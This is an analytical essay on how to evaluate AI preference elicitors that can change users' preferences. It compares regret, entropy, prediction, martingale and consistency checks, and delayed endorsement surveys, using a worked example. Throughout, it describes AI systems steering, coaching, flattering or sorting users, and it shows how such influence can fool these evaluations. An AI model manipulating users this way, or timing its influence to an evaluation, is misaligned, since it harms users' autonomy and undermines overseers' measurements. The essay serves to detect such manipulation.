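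Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than urging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her and helps her order fast food. Alice ends up truly satisfied, so she has nothing to regret if we judge by her final preferences.

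The same thing can happen to a population. A single recommendation suits everyone if they all want the same thing. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) suggests that a group may be easier for an AI system to satisfy the more similar its members' preferences are, which may give the system an incentive to manipulate them.

An elicitor can also bring measured regret to zero without changing what people want, by steering their clicks or coaching their answers so that the evaluator misestimates their preferences. Boutilier and colleagues warn that inferring preferences from behaviour ignores biases such as the pull of an item's popularity or position on the page, and that the recommender may itself induce some of these biases. Suppose an elicitor puts option B at the top of the page and all 100 users in the worked example click on it. An evaluator who treats every click as a preference concludes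 that all 100 want B and that recommending it gives zero regret. But 60 of them still want A, so the true average regret is 0.60, whether judged by their initial or their final preferences.

An independent evaluator who measures preferences again afterwards, using a neutral layout, will detect a wrong estimate, because the 60 people would choose A. But users whose preferences really changed will choose B however the evaluator asks, so detecting the change requires evidence of what they wanted before, or would have wanted without the system's influence.

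### The four elicitors by initial and final preferences

In the worked example, a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, so average regret is the share of users who get the wrong option.

The neutral elicitor follows each user's answer. It gives B to the 18 A-users who said "B" and A to the 4 B-users who said "A", which makes 22 mismatches. No user's preferences have changed, so regret is 0.22 by either yardstick.

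After steering, there are 12 A-users and 88 B-users. On average, 8.4 A-users and 8.8 B-users answer "A", so B is the better guess even for people who say "A", and the system recommends B to everyone. That recommendation is wrong for 12 people by their final preferences and for 60 by their initial preferences. The informing elicitor changes the same people's preferences and makes the same recommendations.

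The sorting elicitor gives A to everyone in its larger group and B to everyone in its smaller one. It makes no mistakes when judged by users' final preferences, but when judged by their initial preferences, it gives the wrong option to 24 B-users in the larger group and 24 A-users in the smaller one.

| Elicitor | Regret by final preferences | Regret by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.22 | 0.22 |
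| Steering | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.48 |
| Informing | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The neutral elicitor ranks last when regret is measured by final preferences and first when it is measured by initial ones. A system that asked nothing and recommended A to everybody would have a regret of 0.40 by initial preferences, so by that measure the other three elicitors are all worse than not asking.

For each elicitor that changed people, the two columns differ by 0.48 because the elicitor moved 48 people towards the option it then recommended. Moving someone away from the recommended option would shrink this gap, so the columns can be equal even if some people changed.

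The logs can also provide evidence of steering or sorting. After either one, no answer changes the recommendation, so the question has an expected value of information of zero. An elicitor that asks a question but makes the same recommendation whatever the reply is worth investigating, though its users might have agreed with one another all along.

### Five yardsticks and the case of Bob

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change. Five of them differ in whose ratings they count. Here R_θ(xₜ) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to what the system does at step t. Each of the five adds up ratings over the steps and, where chance plays a part, averages the total over the possible outcomes.

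| Yardstick | Score | Whose ratings count |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Σₜ R_θ₀(xₜ) | The person before the interaction |
| Real-time | Σₜ R_θₜ(xₜ) | The person at each moment |
| Final | Σₜ R_θ_H(xₜ) | The person at the end, looking back |
| Natural-shift | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ \| π₀) · R_θ(xₜ) | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system |
| Privileged | Σₜ R_θ*(xₜ) | One version of the person, θ*, that somebody has picked out as the right one |

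With some simplification, Carroll and colleagues match several of these scores to current practice. A recommender that learns from clicks as they arrive optimises something like the real-time score. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished responses resembles using the final score, which gives the chatbot an incentive to flatter those people or hide things from them. Learning a model of someone's preferences once and then optimising against it can amount to using the initial score.

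The example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how much the yardsticks differ. Exposure to conspiracy content changes his rating of it from −100 to 100, and his rating of being left alone from 10 to −100. The table compares exposing him at each of three steps with leaving him alone throughout. Regret is the shortfall from the best total possible under a given yardstick. For the final yardstick, the best total is calculated using the ratings Bob ends up with.

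| Yardstick | Total if exposed | Total if left alone | Regret if exposed | Regret if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −300 | 30 | 330 | 0 |
| Real-time | 100 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Final | 300 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural-shift | −300 | 30 | 330 | 0 |
| Privileged (converted Bob) | 300 | −300 | 0 | 600 |

The real-time total includes the initial −100 for converting Bob, but the final total leaves it out because by then he no longer objects. Even with only one step, exposure scores higher on the final total, 100 to 10.

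Regret by final preferences is zero for both of these policies, because a converted Bob could not do better than three exposures and an unconverted Bob could not do better than being left alone. Unlike the final total, this form of regret therefore doesn't reward moving people into states with higher ratings. But it doesn't penalize converting Bob at the first step either, so a system that benefits from converted users in some other way, for instance because they are easier to predict, can convert them without increasing its regret. The real-time measure does worse, since it assigns a regret of 70 to leaving Bob alone.

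A defender of the real-time yardstick can reply that if the ratings are right, Bob is better off converted, and that the Bob of the second and third steps is the one who has to live through them. Carroll and colleagues answer that this reply depends on two disputed assumptions, that ratings from different times can be added together and that the converted Bob's 100 is on the same scale as the earlier Bob's −100. They accept the first in their own work and stay neutral on the second.

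They also consider a repair in which the earlier Bob rates conversion lower for longer horizons, to account for everything that will follow. But the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and the two would keep adjusting their ratings forever. This doesn't refute the real-time yardstick, but its result for Bob depends on a common scale that nobody knows how to measure. In the worked example, the only recommendation comes after the change, so real-time regret equals final regret.

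### Lock-in and the would-be poet

An elicitor cannot alter what somebody wanted last week, which makes initial preferences look like the safe choice. They have two serious faults.

One risk of judging by initial preferences is *lock-in*, in which a system holds a person to the preferences they had when first measured. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to convert him again if he drifts away. Measuring his preferences again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to stay one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about a therapy chatbot with a fixed model of what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start. If Charlie endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot would keep encouraging them even if he was bound to question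 them later.

They also imagine lock-in in *Overcooked*, a video game in which a robot and a person cook together. The person can put onions in pots or deliver finished soups, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If the person initially enjoys only deliveries, a robot scored by those initial preferences has a reason to stop them from ever using an onion, even when that would help the team, in case they come to enjoy it. With the real-time or final yardstick, the robot would still have a reason to interfere, but it would block the plates until the person took up onions, because each soup needs three onions and only one delivery.

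The other fault is that serving someone's initial preferences can require changing them into a person who no longer has those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. His initial preferences imply that it should, and that it should keep encouraging him for as long as it can. Once he is a poet, though, Derek no longer has that ambition. He dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step.

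Judging by final preferences works no better here. The assistant's best policy is then to encourage Derek at every step except the last. He goes back to being an aspiring poet by the final evaluation, and so approves of all that writing. This is another case of offsetting, timed to a known evaluation date.

Judging by initial preferences also assumes that people have some. *Beyond expert users* reports a study in which 25 people answered questions about ten features of a sweater. Each asked for examples or a technical explanation of at least one feature before stating a preference. They went on to state one in 85% of cases after asking for examples and in 75% after asking for an explanation. An early survey would have recorded a blank or a guess for those features, and regret measured against a guess means little.

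The timing of the survey also matters. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people hold short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values at once, and that these can conflict. What people want also changes when they are hungry or when a choice is near. For example, many people plan to wait for a larger reward while both rewards are distant, then take the smaller one when it is close. An evaluator who surveys people a week before the conversation may therefore find regret, judged by their initial preferences, that the elicitor did not cause.

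### Natural-shift and privileged preferences

The natural-shift yardstick avoids one kind of lock-in. If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy habits of thought without the chatbot, later sessions are measured against the preferences he would have grown into. The probability P(θₜ = θ | π₀) must be estimated, usually from a control group. In the worked example, nobody's preferences would have changed without the chatbot, so this yardstick gives the same figures as the initial-preferences yardstick.

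It also gives a system no credit for helping people improve in ways they wouldn't have on their own, which is the purpose of a tutor or therapist. And it can still favour harmful actions. Left alone, Derek remains an aspiring poet, so his natural preferences still favour pushing him into poetry. Carroll and colleagues find the same problem with clickbait. Readers who never receive it continue to rate it highly, so a system judged by their natural preferences serves it to everyone, and the readers who do receive it become disillusioned.

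Privileged preferences can allow for improvement, because the evaluator may choose a θ* that the user has not reached yet. A common choice is what the user would want if well informed. Suppose that option A is not refundable, and that the same 48 A-users would prefer B if they knew. Judged by those informed preferences, the informing elicitor has a regret of 0.12. The neutral elicitor, which left everyone uninformed and changed nobody's preferences, now looks much worse, with a regret of about 0.41 if the 48 people are spread evenly across the two answers.

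The steering elicitor also gets 0.12 because it made the same recommendations, even though it never mentioned the refund terms. No choice of θ* can distinguish the two elicitors in this example, so the evaluator still needs the conversation logs.

In a narrow case such as the refund terms, an evaluator can approximate θ* by telling a separate group of users the missing fact and then asking what they want. Approximating θ* in general is much harder. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could recover a person's one "true" reward function, if there is such a thing. The evaluator would have to correct for every bias in the person's feedback or put the person in ideal conditions for judging, and one philosopher they cite thought an ideal judge would have to be omniscient. An evaluator who picks θ* without doing either is deciding what is good for the user.

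Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each of five objectives for Bob, Derek, the clickbait reader and two other invented users. They judge that every objective leads to undesirable behaviour in at least one case, though they invite readers to dispute this. They also propose a stricter test, which requires every version of the user to approve of the policy. This test avoids those failures, but in Bob's case it rules out any action by the system.

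## Measuring how concentrated the system's beliefs become

Posterior concentration is a property of the elicitor's beliefs, so researchers can calculate it at any point in a conversation and, unlike regret, without estimating what the user wants. But those beliefs can narrow because the user changed or because the elicitor is overconfident, as well as because the elicitor learned something.

### Entropy and information gain

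The usual measure of concentration is *entropy*:

H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) · log₂ p(θ)

Here p(θ) is the probability that the elicitor assigns to state θ. Entropy is zero when one state has probability 1 and reaches its maximum of log₂ N bits when all N states are equally probable. In the worked example, an elicitor given only the 60/40 split starts with 0.971 bits of entropy per user.

With entropy as the measure of uncertainty, the expected information gain from a question q with possible answers r is

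EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σᵣ P(r | q) · H(θ | r)

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) also gives an equivalent form, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the elicitor knew θ. Its example is a game of Twenty Questions in which the player already knows that the mystery person is a man born in the twentieth century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and 0.17 bits would remain if the player knew who the man was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is nearly as uncertain, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the player knew who he was, so that question gains 0.01 bits.

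*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) proves that the expected gain also equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the elicitor's beliefs after the answer and before it. A high score therefore means the elicitor expects its beliefs to change a lot, but the formula has no term for whether they move closer to the truth.

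Elicitation researchers use these quantities because they need only a model of the user, and because each candidate question's score updates as answers come in. Choosing questions this way also works. In Twenty Questions, Choudhury and colleagues' system won 37.4 percentage points more often, on average, than a language model that was only prompted to ask good questions. *VISTA* (2026) infers a user's values from a few survey answers. It picks the question expected to reveal most about the user's answers to a separate set of target questions, since a question can improve the general picture of someone without helping to predict anything of interest. It stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal less than a set fraction of what the best first question was expected to reveal. In a system that can change its users, such a rule would favour steering, because once the target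 answers have become predictable, no question can reveal much more, and the short conversation looks like efficient learning.

Like the proof for REVOIR, the formula depends on an assumption that steering violates. Choudhury and colleagues assume that the elicitor's current beliefs about θ don't depend on which question it chooses. When that assumption fails, a fall in entropy no longer measures only learning.

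Entropy figures from different systems are also hard to compare. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) scores pieces of information using a language model's probabilities and treats the scores as specific to each model, because the probabilities may not be calibrated across models. Choudhury and colleagues' system generates a list of guesses, discards those that conflict with the answers so far and gives the rest equal probability. Its entropy is then the logarithm of the number of guesses left, so eight remaining guesses give three bits whether the system discarded a ninth or never generated it.

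### Where the fall in entropy comes from

With the neutral elicitor, 46 of the 100 users answer "A". The elicitor then assigns a 91% probability to each of them being an A-user, which leaves 0.426 bits of uncertainty. The other 54 answer "B", and it assigns a 67% probability to each of them being a B-user, which leaves 0.918 bits. The average uncertainty across the 100 users is 0.692 bits, 0.279 bits less than before the question.

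The steering elicitor first converts 48 A-users, which changes the split to 12 to 88 and lowers entropy to 0.529 bits before it has asked anything. Its question then lowers the average entropy to 0.386 bits. Of the total drop of 0.585 bits, 0.442 comes from changing users and 0.144 from the question (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

| Elicitor | Start | After changing users | After the question | Fall from changing users | Fall from the question |
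|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.279 |
| Steering | 0.971 | 0.529 | 0.386 | 0.442 | 0.144 |
| Sorting | 0.971 | 0 | 0 | 0.971 | 0 |
| Informing | 0.971 | 0.529 | 0.386 | 0.442 | 0.144 |

The steering elicitor learned about half as much from its question as the neutral elicitor did, yet its entropy fell twice as much in total. The sorting elicitor gets a perfect score even though it learns nothing from its question. An evaluator who sees only the first and third columns would rank the neutral elicitor last.

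Splitting the fall in entropy into two parts requires the middle column, which an elicitor's logs may not contain. The entropy there is 0.529 only if the elicitor's model accounts for the elicitor's own influence. Suppose the model leaves that influence out and still assumes a 60/40 split. About 83 users answer "B", and the model gives each of them only a 67% probability of being a B-user. Its average entropy after the question is 0.83 bits, which is worse than the neutral elicitor's. The users and their answers are the same in both cases, so the score depends on the model as well as on the people. If the developer later refits the model to recent users, the score will improve from 0.83 to 0.386 even though the elicitor treats people exactly as before.

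### Predicting choices the elicitor has not seen

An elicitor can be certain but wrong, so researchers often test its beliefs on *held-out choices*. The user makes some decisions that the elicitor doesn't see, and the evaluator checks how well the elicitor predicts them.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested generative active task elicitation (GATE), in which a language model interviews the user. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or what a valid email address looks like. Comparison groups wrote a description of their preferences or, for the articles, labelled examples from a fixed collection. All 388 participants then judged a held-out set of 16 articles, 28 situations involving bread or 54 email addresses. GPT-4 read each person's transcript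 and gave the probability that they had said yes to each case.

The score, p(correct), is the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. If the model put 0.8 on "yes", it scores 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues chose this over plain accuracy because, in pilot runs, GPT-4 tended to predict the same answer for a whole test set when it had to commit to yes or no. They also reported AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks the cases a person accepted above the ones they rejected, but the gains in AUROC were smaller and noisier. Their main result rewards speed by adding up the improvement in p(correct) over each minute of the interview. By that measure, open-ended interview questions beat the comparison methods for articles and emails and roughly matched written descriptions for the bread task.

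Held-out choices also show when people have misdescribed their own preferences. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An elicitor that took the written rule literally would have confidently predicted that the participant would reject that address.

But a prediction score also rises if the elicitor makes people easier to predict. Here is p(correct) for the worked example, measured against choices users make after the interaction and against choices they made beforehand, which the evaluator kept secret. An elicitor using only the 60/40 split would score 0.52.

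| Elicitor | p(correct) on later choices | p(correct) on earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Steering | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Sorting | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Informing | 0.85 | 0.45 |

Li and colleagues collected their held-out choices after the interview, so they needed other evidence that the interview had not changed people's preferences. Citing Krueger and colleagues' work on models that make behaviour easier to predict, they compared the share of interviewed participants who said yes to each test case with the share among people who had only written a description. The two shares were generally close when plotted, and they concluded that the interviews had not shifted preferences.

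That is more than most elicitation studies attempt, but it is a weak check. They reported no statistical test. Only 26 to 30 people wrote descriptions on each topic, so when opinion on a case is evenly split, the share saying yes has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Comparing shares would also miss changes in opposite directions that cancel out, as happens with the sorting elicitor. The comparison group had also spent up to five minutes putting its preferences into words, so any effect of reflection would appear in both groups. Still, nobody had trained this interviewer to make its users predictable, so there was little reason to expect a large shift. The result is reassuring about a short interview by a model with no training incentive to steer users, but an evaluator can infer little from it about a product whose developer tunes it on prediction scores.

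Participants could look back at their interview while judging the test cases, which could also have led to a high score. Li and colleagues told them not to follow the transcript where it conflicted with their intuition but couldn't verify that they complied. Anyone who tried to stay consistent with what they had told the interviewer would have become more predictable, even if their preferences hadn't changed.

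### The average-posterior check

Under honest Bayesian learning, an elicitor's average belief across users should stay the same, which an evaluator can test. If the elicitor starts out 60% sure that each user prefers A, some answers will raise that figure and others will lower it, but the average should remain 60%. If the elicitor could predict which way the average would move, it should have adjusted its starting belief already. The neutral elicitor ends up 91.3% sure of A for each of 46 users and 33.3% sure for each of the other 54. The first group contributes 42 expected A-users and the second 18, for a total of 60 of the 100 users.

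A sequence of beliefs is a *martingale* if the expected value of the next belief, given what is known now, equals the current belief. Armstrong and colleagues show that an unriggable learner's expected conclusions form a martingale, so if an elicitor's do not, that is evidence that its actions have shifted its own conclusion.

The steering elicitor's average posterior for A is 0.12, far below 0.60. The version that doesn't model its own influence averages 0.43, so it fails the check too. But if the elicitor's model is wrong, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how many people's preferences changed.

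The sorting elicitor passes this check when results are averaged over all users but fails it within each group, as it did on the test for riggability. The rule applies to everything the elicitor knew beforehand, which here includes each user's birthday, and not only to its starting probability. The evaluator therefore needs the same information about users that the elicitor has, and should repeat the check within groups defined by that information.

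He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, developed a regression version of this check to study how language models reason. For each problem they took the model's belief at the start of its reasoning, b, and the change in that belief by the end, Δb, and fitted

Δb = β₀ + β₁ · b

The score is the slope β₁, which should be zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive slope means that beliefs move further in the direction they already leaned. An evaluator using this method should also look at β₀, because if an elicitor shifts every user towards B by the same amount, the slope is zero and the whole shift appears in β₀. The evaluator could not detect the sorting elicitor, which starts with the same 60% for everyone, from either number.

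The developer must estimate the prior from a control group of users whom the elicitor has not steered. If the estimate comes from last month's users and the elicitor steered them too, the prior for A and the average posterior will both be 0.12, and the elicitor will pass the check despite its steering. With 100 users and a prior estimated from a survey of 100 others, sampling error alone often produces a gap of five or six points between the prior and the average posterior, so the check would easily catch 48 conversions but could miss five.

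An elicitor, especially a language model, can also fail without changing the user. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested older models. When the models predicted simulated coin tosses, their beliefs behaved like a martingale over short sequences but not over longer ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from Bayesian updating in an ordinary-language task. He and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4, on event forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of research papers. They found violations of the martingale property across models, topics and prompts, usually because the model became more attached to its first view. Larger violations, as measured by their score, also predicted lower accuracy where the right answer was known.

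A failed check needs a second test before the evaluator attributes it to steering. The evaluator can run the elicitor on simulated users whose preferences cannot change. If its average posterior still drifts, the way it updates is at least part of the problem. If it passes with simulated users and fails with real ones, steering becomes a more likely explanation, though the difference could also arise because simulated users may give less noisy answers than people do.

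### Narrow beliefs that are wrong

Choudhury and colleagues found that language models start out heavily overconfident in a few guesses, even when prompted for variety. As the conversation got longer, models such as GPT-4o kept proposing guesses that contradicted earlier answers, and their premature confidence got worse. The researchers therefore filter the guesses and give the remaining ones equal probability. Without these steps, low entropy may reflect the model's tendencies more than the user's answers.

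A faulty model of how people answer has a similar effect. Suppose the neutral elicitor asks its question three times and treats the answers as independent evidence, but every user repeats their first answer, including the 18 A-users who fail to recognise A from its description. The second and third answers then add no information. The elicitor nevertheless assigns a 95% probability that someone who says "B" three times is a B-user, when the true figure is still 67%. Its reported entropy falls from 0.692 to 0.17 bits. Its average posterior for A falls to 0.49, so it also fails the average-posterior check, even though it hasn't changed any preferences.

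Beliefs can go wrong in the same way if the elicitor influences the answers. *Coaching* means getting people to answer as the elicitor's model predicts, without necessarily changing what they want. If the elicitor coaches all 100 users into saying "B" three times, it becomes 95% sure that each of them wants B, even though 60 still want A. Its entropy is 0.30 bits, a better score than the steering elicitor's 0.386.

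In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a system on people's comparisons of its behaviour. The training algorithm assumes that people make those comparisons by some rule, and it learns the wrong preferences if they use a different one. Researchers usually respond by improving the assumed rule. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately coached people to bring their answers closer to the rule instead. They say explicitly that they want to change how people express their preferences and not the preferences themselves.

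Participants learned a simple delivery game, in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One possible rule is to prefer the route that collects more points within the clip. Another is to prefer the route whose moves depart least from the best possible play. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the second the regret model, but it concerns moves in a game and is separate from the regret of a recommendation. They tried three interventions:

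1. They displayed each route's score under one of the rules, without telling participants to use it.
2. They trained participants to apply one of the rules. In a follow-up, they did this in the delivery game and then tested people in a different game.
3. They changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

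The table gives the effect on how closely people's choices fitted the target rule, compared with the control group.

| Intervention | People per condition | Collect more points | Make better moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on display | 39 and 43, against 42 controls | Closer fit (p < 0.01) | Closer fit (p < 0.01) |
| Training | 10 | Closer fit (p < 0.01) | Closer fit (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Closer fit (p < 0.01) | No meaningful difference |
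| New wording | 9 | Slightly closer fit (p < 0.05) | Slightly closer fit, not significant |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two new wordings in a version of the game where tunnels move the vehicle at random. Neither wording had a significant effect on the rule it targeted, but "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved choices towards a rule the researchers had not targeted.

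The groups in the training and wording experiments were tiny, and each person made dozens of choices, which the tests compare individually. A few people's habits could therefore account for more of the result than the p-values suggest. The evidence is strongest for displayed scores and suggestive for wording.

Closer fit does not always mean better learning. In one comparison, people trained in the points rule followed it more closely than untrained people did, yet an algorithm that assumed that rule learned less well from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, since choices made by counting points within a clip may not be enough to determine what each thing in the game is worth. In most of their other comparisons, closer fit did improve learning. They could tell whether learning had improved only because they had set the point values themselves.

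With a real product, the evaluator doesn't know users' true values. Their answers could fit the model more closely because they express their preferences more clearly, have been coached, or have actually changed their preferences. The average-posterior check doesn't distinguish between these causes. For the 100 coached users, the average posterior for A is 0.05, which looks like even more steering than 0.12. Measuring preferences again in a neutral format, as with the misleading clicks in the regret example, would separate the coached users from the converted ones.

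### Would a steered user pass a consistency test?

Survey researchers have another way to find out whether an answer reflects a real preference, which is to ask again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this idea to RLHF. They argue that many of the ratings that developers collect are not stable preferences at all. Some people answer only because the task demands it, and others construct a preference on the spot. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four kinds of test:

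- **Time.** Does the person rate the same item similarly on another occasion?
- **Framing.** Do two wordings of the same request get similar ratings?
- **Order.** Does the rating survive a change in the order of presentation?
- **Related items.** Does the person take a coherent position across different items that concern the same value?

Their main experiments cover time and framing, using existing sets of ratings on 100-point scales. One annotator rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the assistant's greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across three pairs of prompts that one researcher judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Some of those differences may reflect distinctions that the annotators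 saw and the researcher didn't.

To test whether inconsistency affects the overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five annotators, each panel deciding by majority whether a prompt was harmful. They found that filtering out the less consistent annotators flipped the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also rated prompts as about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not cancel out as random noise would. However, while 17 prompts flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent half, 11 flipped when they contained only the less consistent half, so some of the flipping may come from using a different subset of people.

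The filter also measured consistency without repeating questions. It compared how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied in random sets of that person's ratings. Someone would score as inconsistent for carefully distinguishing mild from serious prompts within a theme, and as reliable for giving them all the same rating. If an elicitor steered people into uniform opinions, they would count as better sources of preference data under this measure.

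Repeated questions have a similar weakness. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator asks each user "A or B?" twice, and the errors in the two answers are independent. A B-user gives the same answer both times 82% of the time, and an A-user 58% of the time. Converting A-users into B-users therefore makes the group's answers more consistent if both questions come after the conversion. It makes them less consistent if one question comes before the elicitor interacts with the user and the other comes after.

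| Elicitor | Same answer twice, both asked afterwards | Same answer twice, one asked before and one after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 68% | 68% |
| Steering | 79% | 56% |
| Sorting | 68% | 50% |
| Informing | 79% | 56% |

A steered user whose new preference is firm would pass consistency tests across time, framing and order, because the preference is now real. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss annotators who consistently apply an unusual reading of a word such as "helpful". These checks measure whether a view is stable, not where it came from. They are better at detecting coached answers, which may change when the question is reworded. The test of related items might detect steering if the elicitor changed only one preference. For example, a traveller it has talked into non-refundable flights may still insist on refundable hotel rooms.

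Asking users once before and once after they use the elicitor is the more promising use of repetition. It tracks each user, so it detects even the sorting elicitor. But the neutral elicitor's users contradict themselves 32% of the time, though none of them has changed. A before-and-after figure of 56% is therefore hard to interpret until the evaluator knows how often people contradict themselves without using the elicitor.

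## Asking users later whether they endorse the result

Delayed endorsement is the share of users who approve of the outcome when asked later. An evaluator can measure it with only a survey, without a utility function or access to the elicitor's beliefs, and the people who live with the result are the ones who judge it. But if the elicitor changed what users want and the change lasted, they will judge the result by their new preferences.

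### What to ask, when to ask and who should ask

A follow-up survey can ask about several things, and a user may approve of one and object to another:

- **Satisfaction.** "How happy are you with the flight you took?" The answer reflects what the traveller wants on the day of the survey, and also luck, such as whether the plane was late.
- **Willingness to choose again.** The evaluator shows the original options in a neutral layout and asks which one the user would take now. The evaluator can compare this answer directly with one from before the interaction. It is more informative if something depends on it, such as a chance to return or exchange the product.
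- **Approval of how the choice was reached.** Users can judge this only if they know what happened. The evaluator may first have to explain, for example, that the assistant praised one flight and put the other at the bottom of the page.

A traveller might enjoy the direct flight and say they would book it again, but still resent how the assistant persuaded them to choose it. Whether the change in their preferences was acceptable also depends on their earlier wishes about how their preferences should change.

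The evaluator should wait long enough for the user to experience the outcome and for short-lived influence to wear off. For a flight, that means asking after the trip. With a longer wait, more people forget the conversation, change their minds for unrelated reasons or stop answering surveys. The evaluator should fix several dates in advance and keep them out of the elicitor's training, so that the elicitor can't time its influence to them as Derek's assistant did.

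As with the early survey, neither the elicitor nor its developer should ask the questions. The evaluator also has to decide whether the elicitor may contact users before the later survey, because a few messages about the merits of option B could sustain a preference for B that would otherwise fade. Forbidding contact is simple for a system that people use once, but for an assistant they use every day, it changes the product under test. One compromise is to pause the assistant for a random subset of users and compare their answers with those of users who kept using it.

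### The four elicitors after a delay

In the worked example, suppose that users endorse a recommendation exactly when it matches what they want on the day of the survey, and that everyone answers. The neutral elicitor gave 78 of its 100 users the right option and didn't change anyone's preferences, so its endorsement rate is 78% whenever the evaluator asks.

The steering elicitor recommended B to everyone and left 88 people wanting B, so it scores 88% if the survey comes immediately. Let r be the share of the 48 changed users who later *revert*, meaning that they go back to wanting A. Each of them has B and no longer wants it, so

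Delayed endorsement = 88 − 48r

The steering elicitor's score falls below the neutral elicitor's 78% only if more than 10 of the 48 people it converted (about 21%) later revert. If half revert, it scores 64%, and if all revert, it scores 40%. It can therefore beat the neutral elicitor by keeping 39 of the 48 converted, which gives a developer judged on delayed endorsement a reason to make the changes last.

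The sorting elicitor starts at 100% and also changed the preferences of 48 people. If a fraction r of them later revert, its score is (100 − 48r)%, which falls below 78% only if r is more than about 0.46.

The informing elicitor told people that A is not refundable, which is still true when they are surveyed. If nobody forgets it, that elicitor's score stays at 88% while the steering elicitor's score falls. A delay can therefore distinguish two systems with the same regret and posterior concentration, but only if the effect of praise fades faster than the memory of a fact. That may not hold, because people do forget refund terms and some remember slogans for decades.

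These figures also assume that everyone answers the survey, but unhappy users are often the first to close their accounts and ignore emails. The last column of the table shows what the evaluator would measure if three-quarters of the dissatisfied users left before the survey.

| Elicitor | Asked immediately | After half of the steered or sorted users revert | The same, after three-quarters of dissatisfied users leave |
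|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 78% | 78% | 93% |
| Steering | 88% | 64% | 88% |
| Sorting | 100% | 76% | 93% |
| Informing (nobody forgets) | 88% | 88% | 97% |

With the steering elicitor, 36 people are dissatisfied after the reversions, and 27 of them leave. Of the 73 who remain, 64 (88%) approve. Approval was also 88% immediately after the conversation, so an evaluator who compares the two surveys would conclude that nobody had second thoughts.

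The neutral elicitor still ranks above the steering one in the last column, but its lead shrinks from 14 points to 6. That lead depends on dissatisfied users leaving at the same rate in both groups. If all of the neutral elicitor's users answered, it would score 78% and appear 10 points worse than the steering one.

An evaluator can show how much the missing answers matter by calculating the score twice. The steering elicitor scores 64% if none of the 27 missing users approve and 91% if all of them do. The neutral elicitor's range is 78% to about 95%. The ranges overlap, so the survey alone can't rank the two systems. Refund and cancellation records can narrow the ranges, because they cover people who have left.

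### Do people come to like what they chose?

The calculation also assumes that people with the wrong option stay dissatisfied, but some may come to like it. If a quarter of the dissatisfied users did so, and half of the steered users had reverted, the endorsement rate would rise from 78% to 83.5% for the neutral elicitor and from 64% to 73% for the steering elicitor, which gains more because it made more mistakes.

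Psychologists have studied a version of this, *choice-induced preference change*, since a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm. In the standard test, the *free-choice paradigm*, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. Researchers call the rise plus the fall the *spread*. They usually explain it by cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about rejecting something good and relieve the discomfort by thinking less of it.

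Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that this test would find a spread even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose someone rates two albums at 7 out of 10. Ratings are imprecise, so she probably likes one a little more than the other, and when she has to choose, she tends to pick that one. When she rates them again, the random errors are different, and the album she has always liked more is likely to get the higher score. The spread appears because the experimenter sorts the albums by her choice, which reveals a preference she already had.

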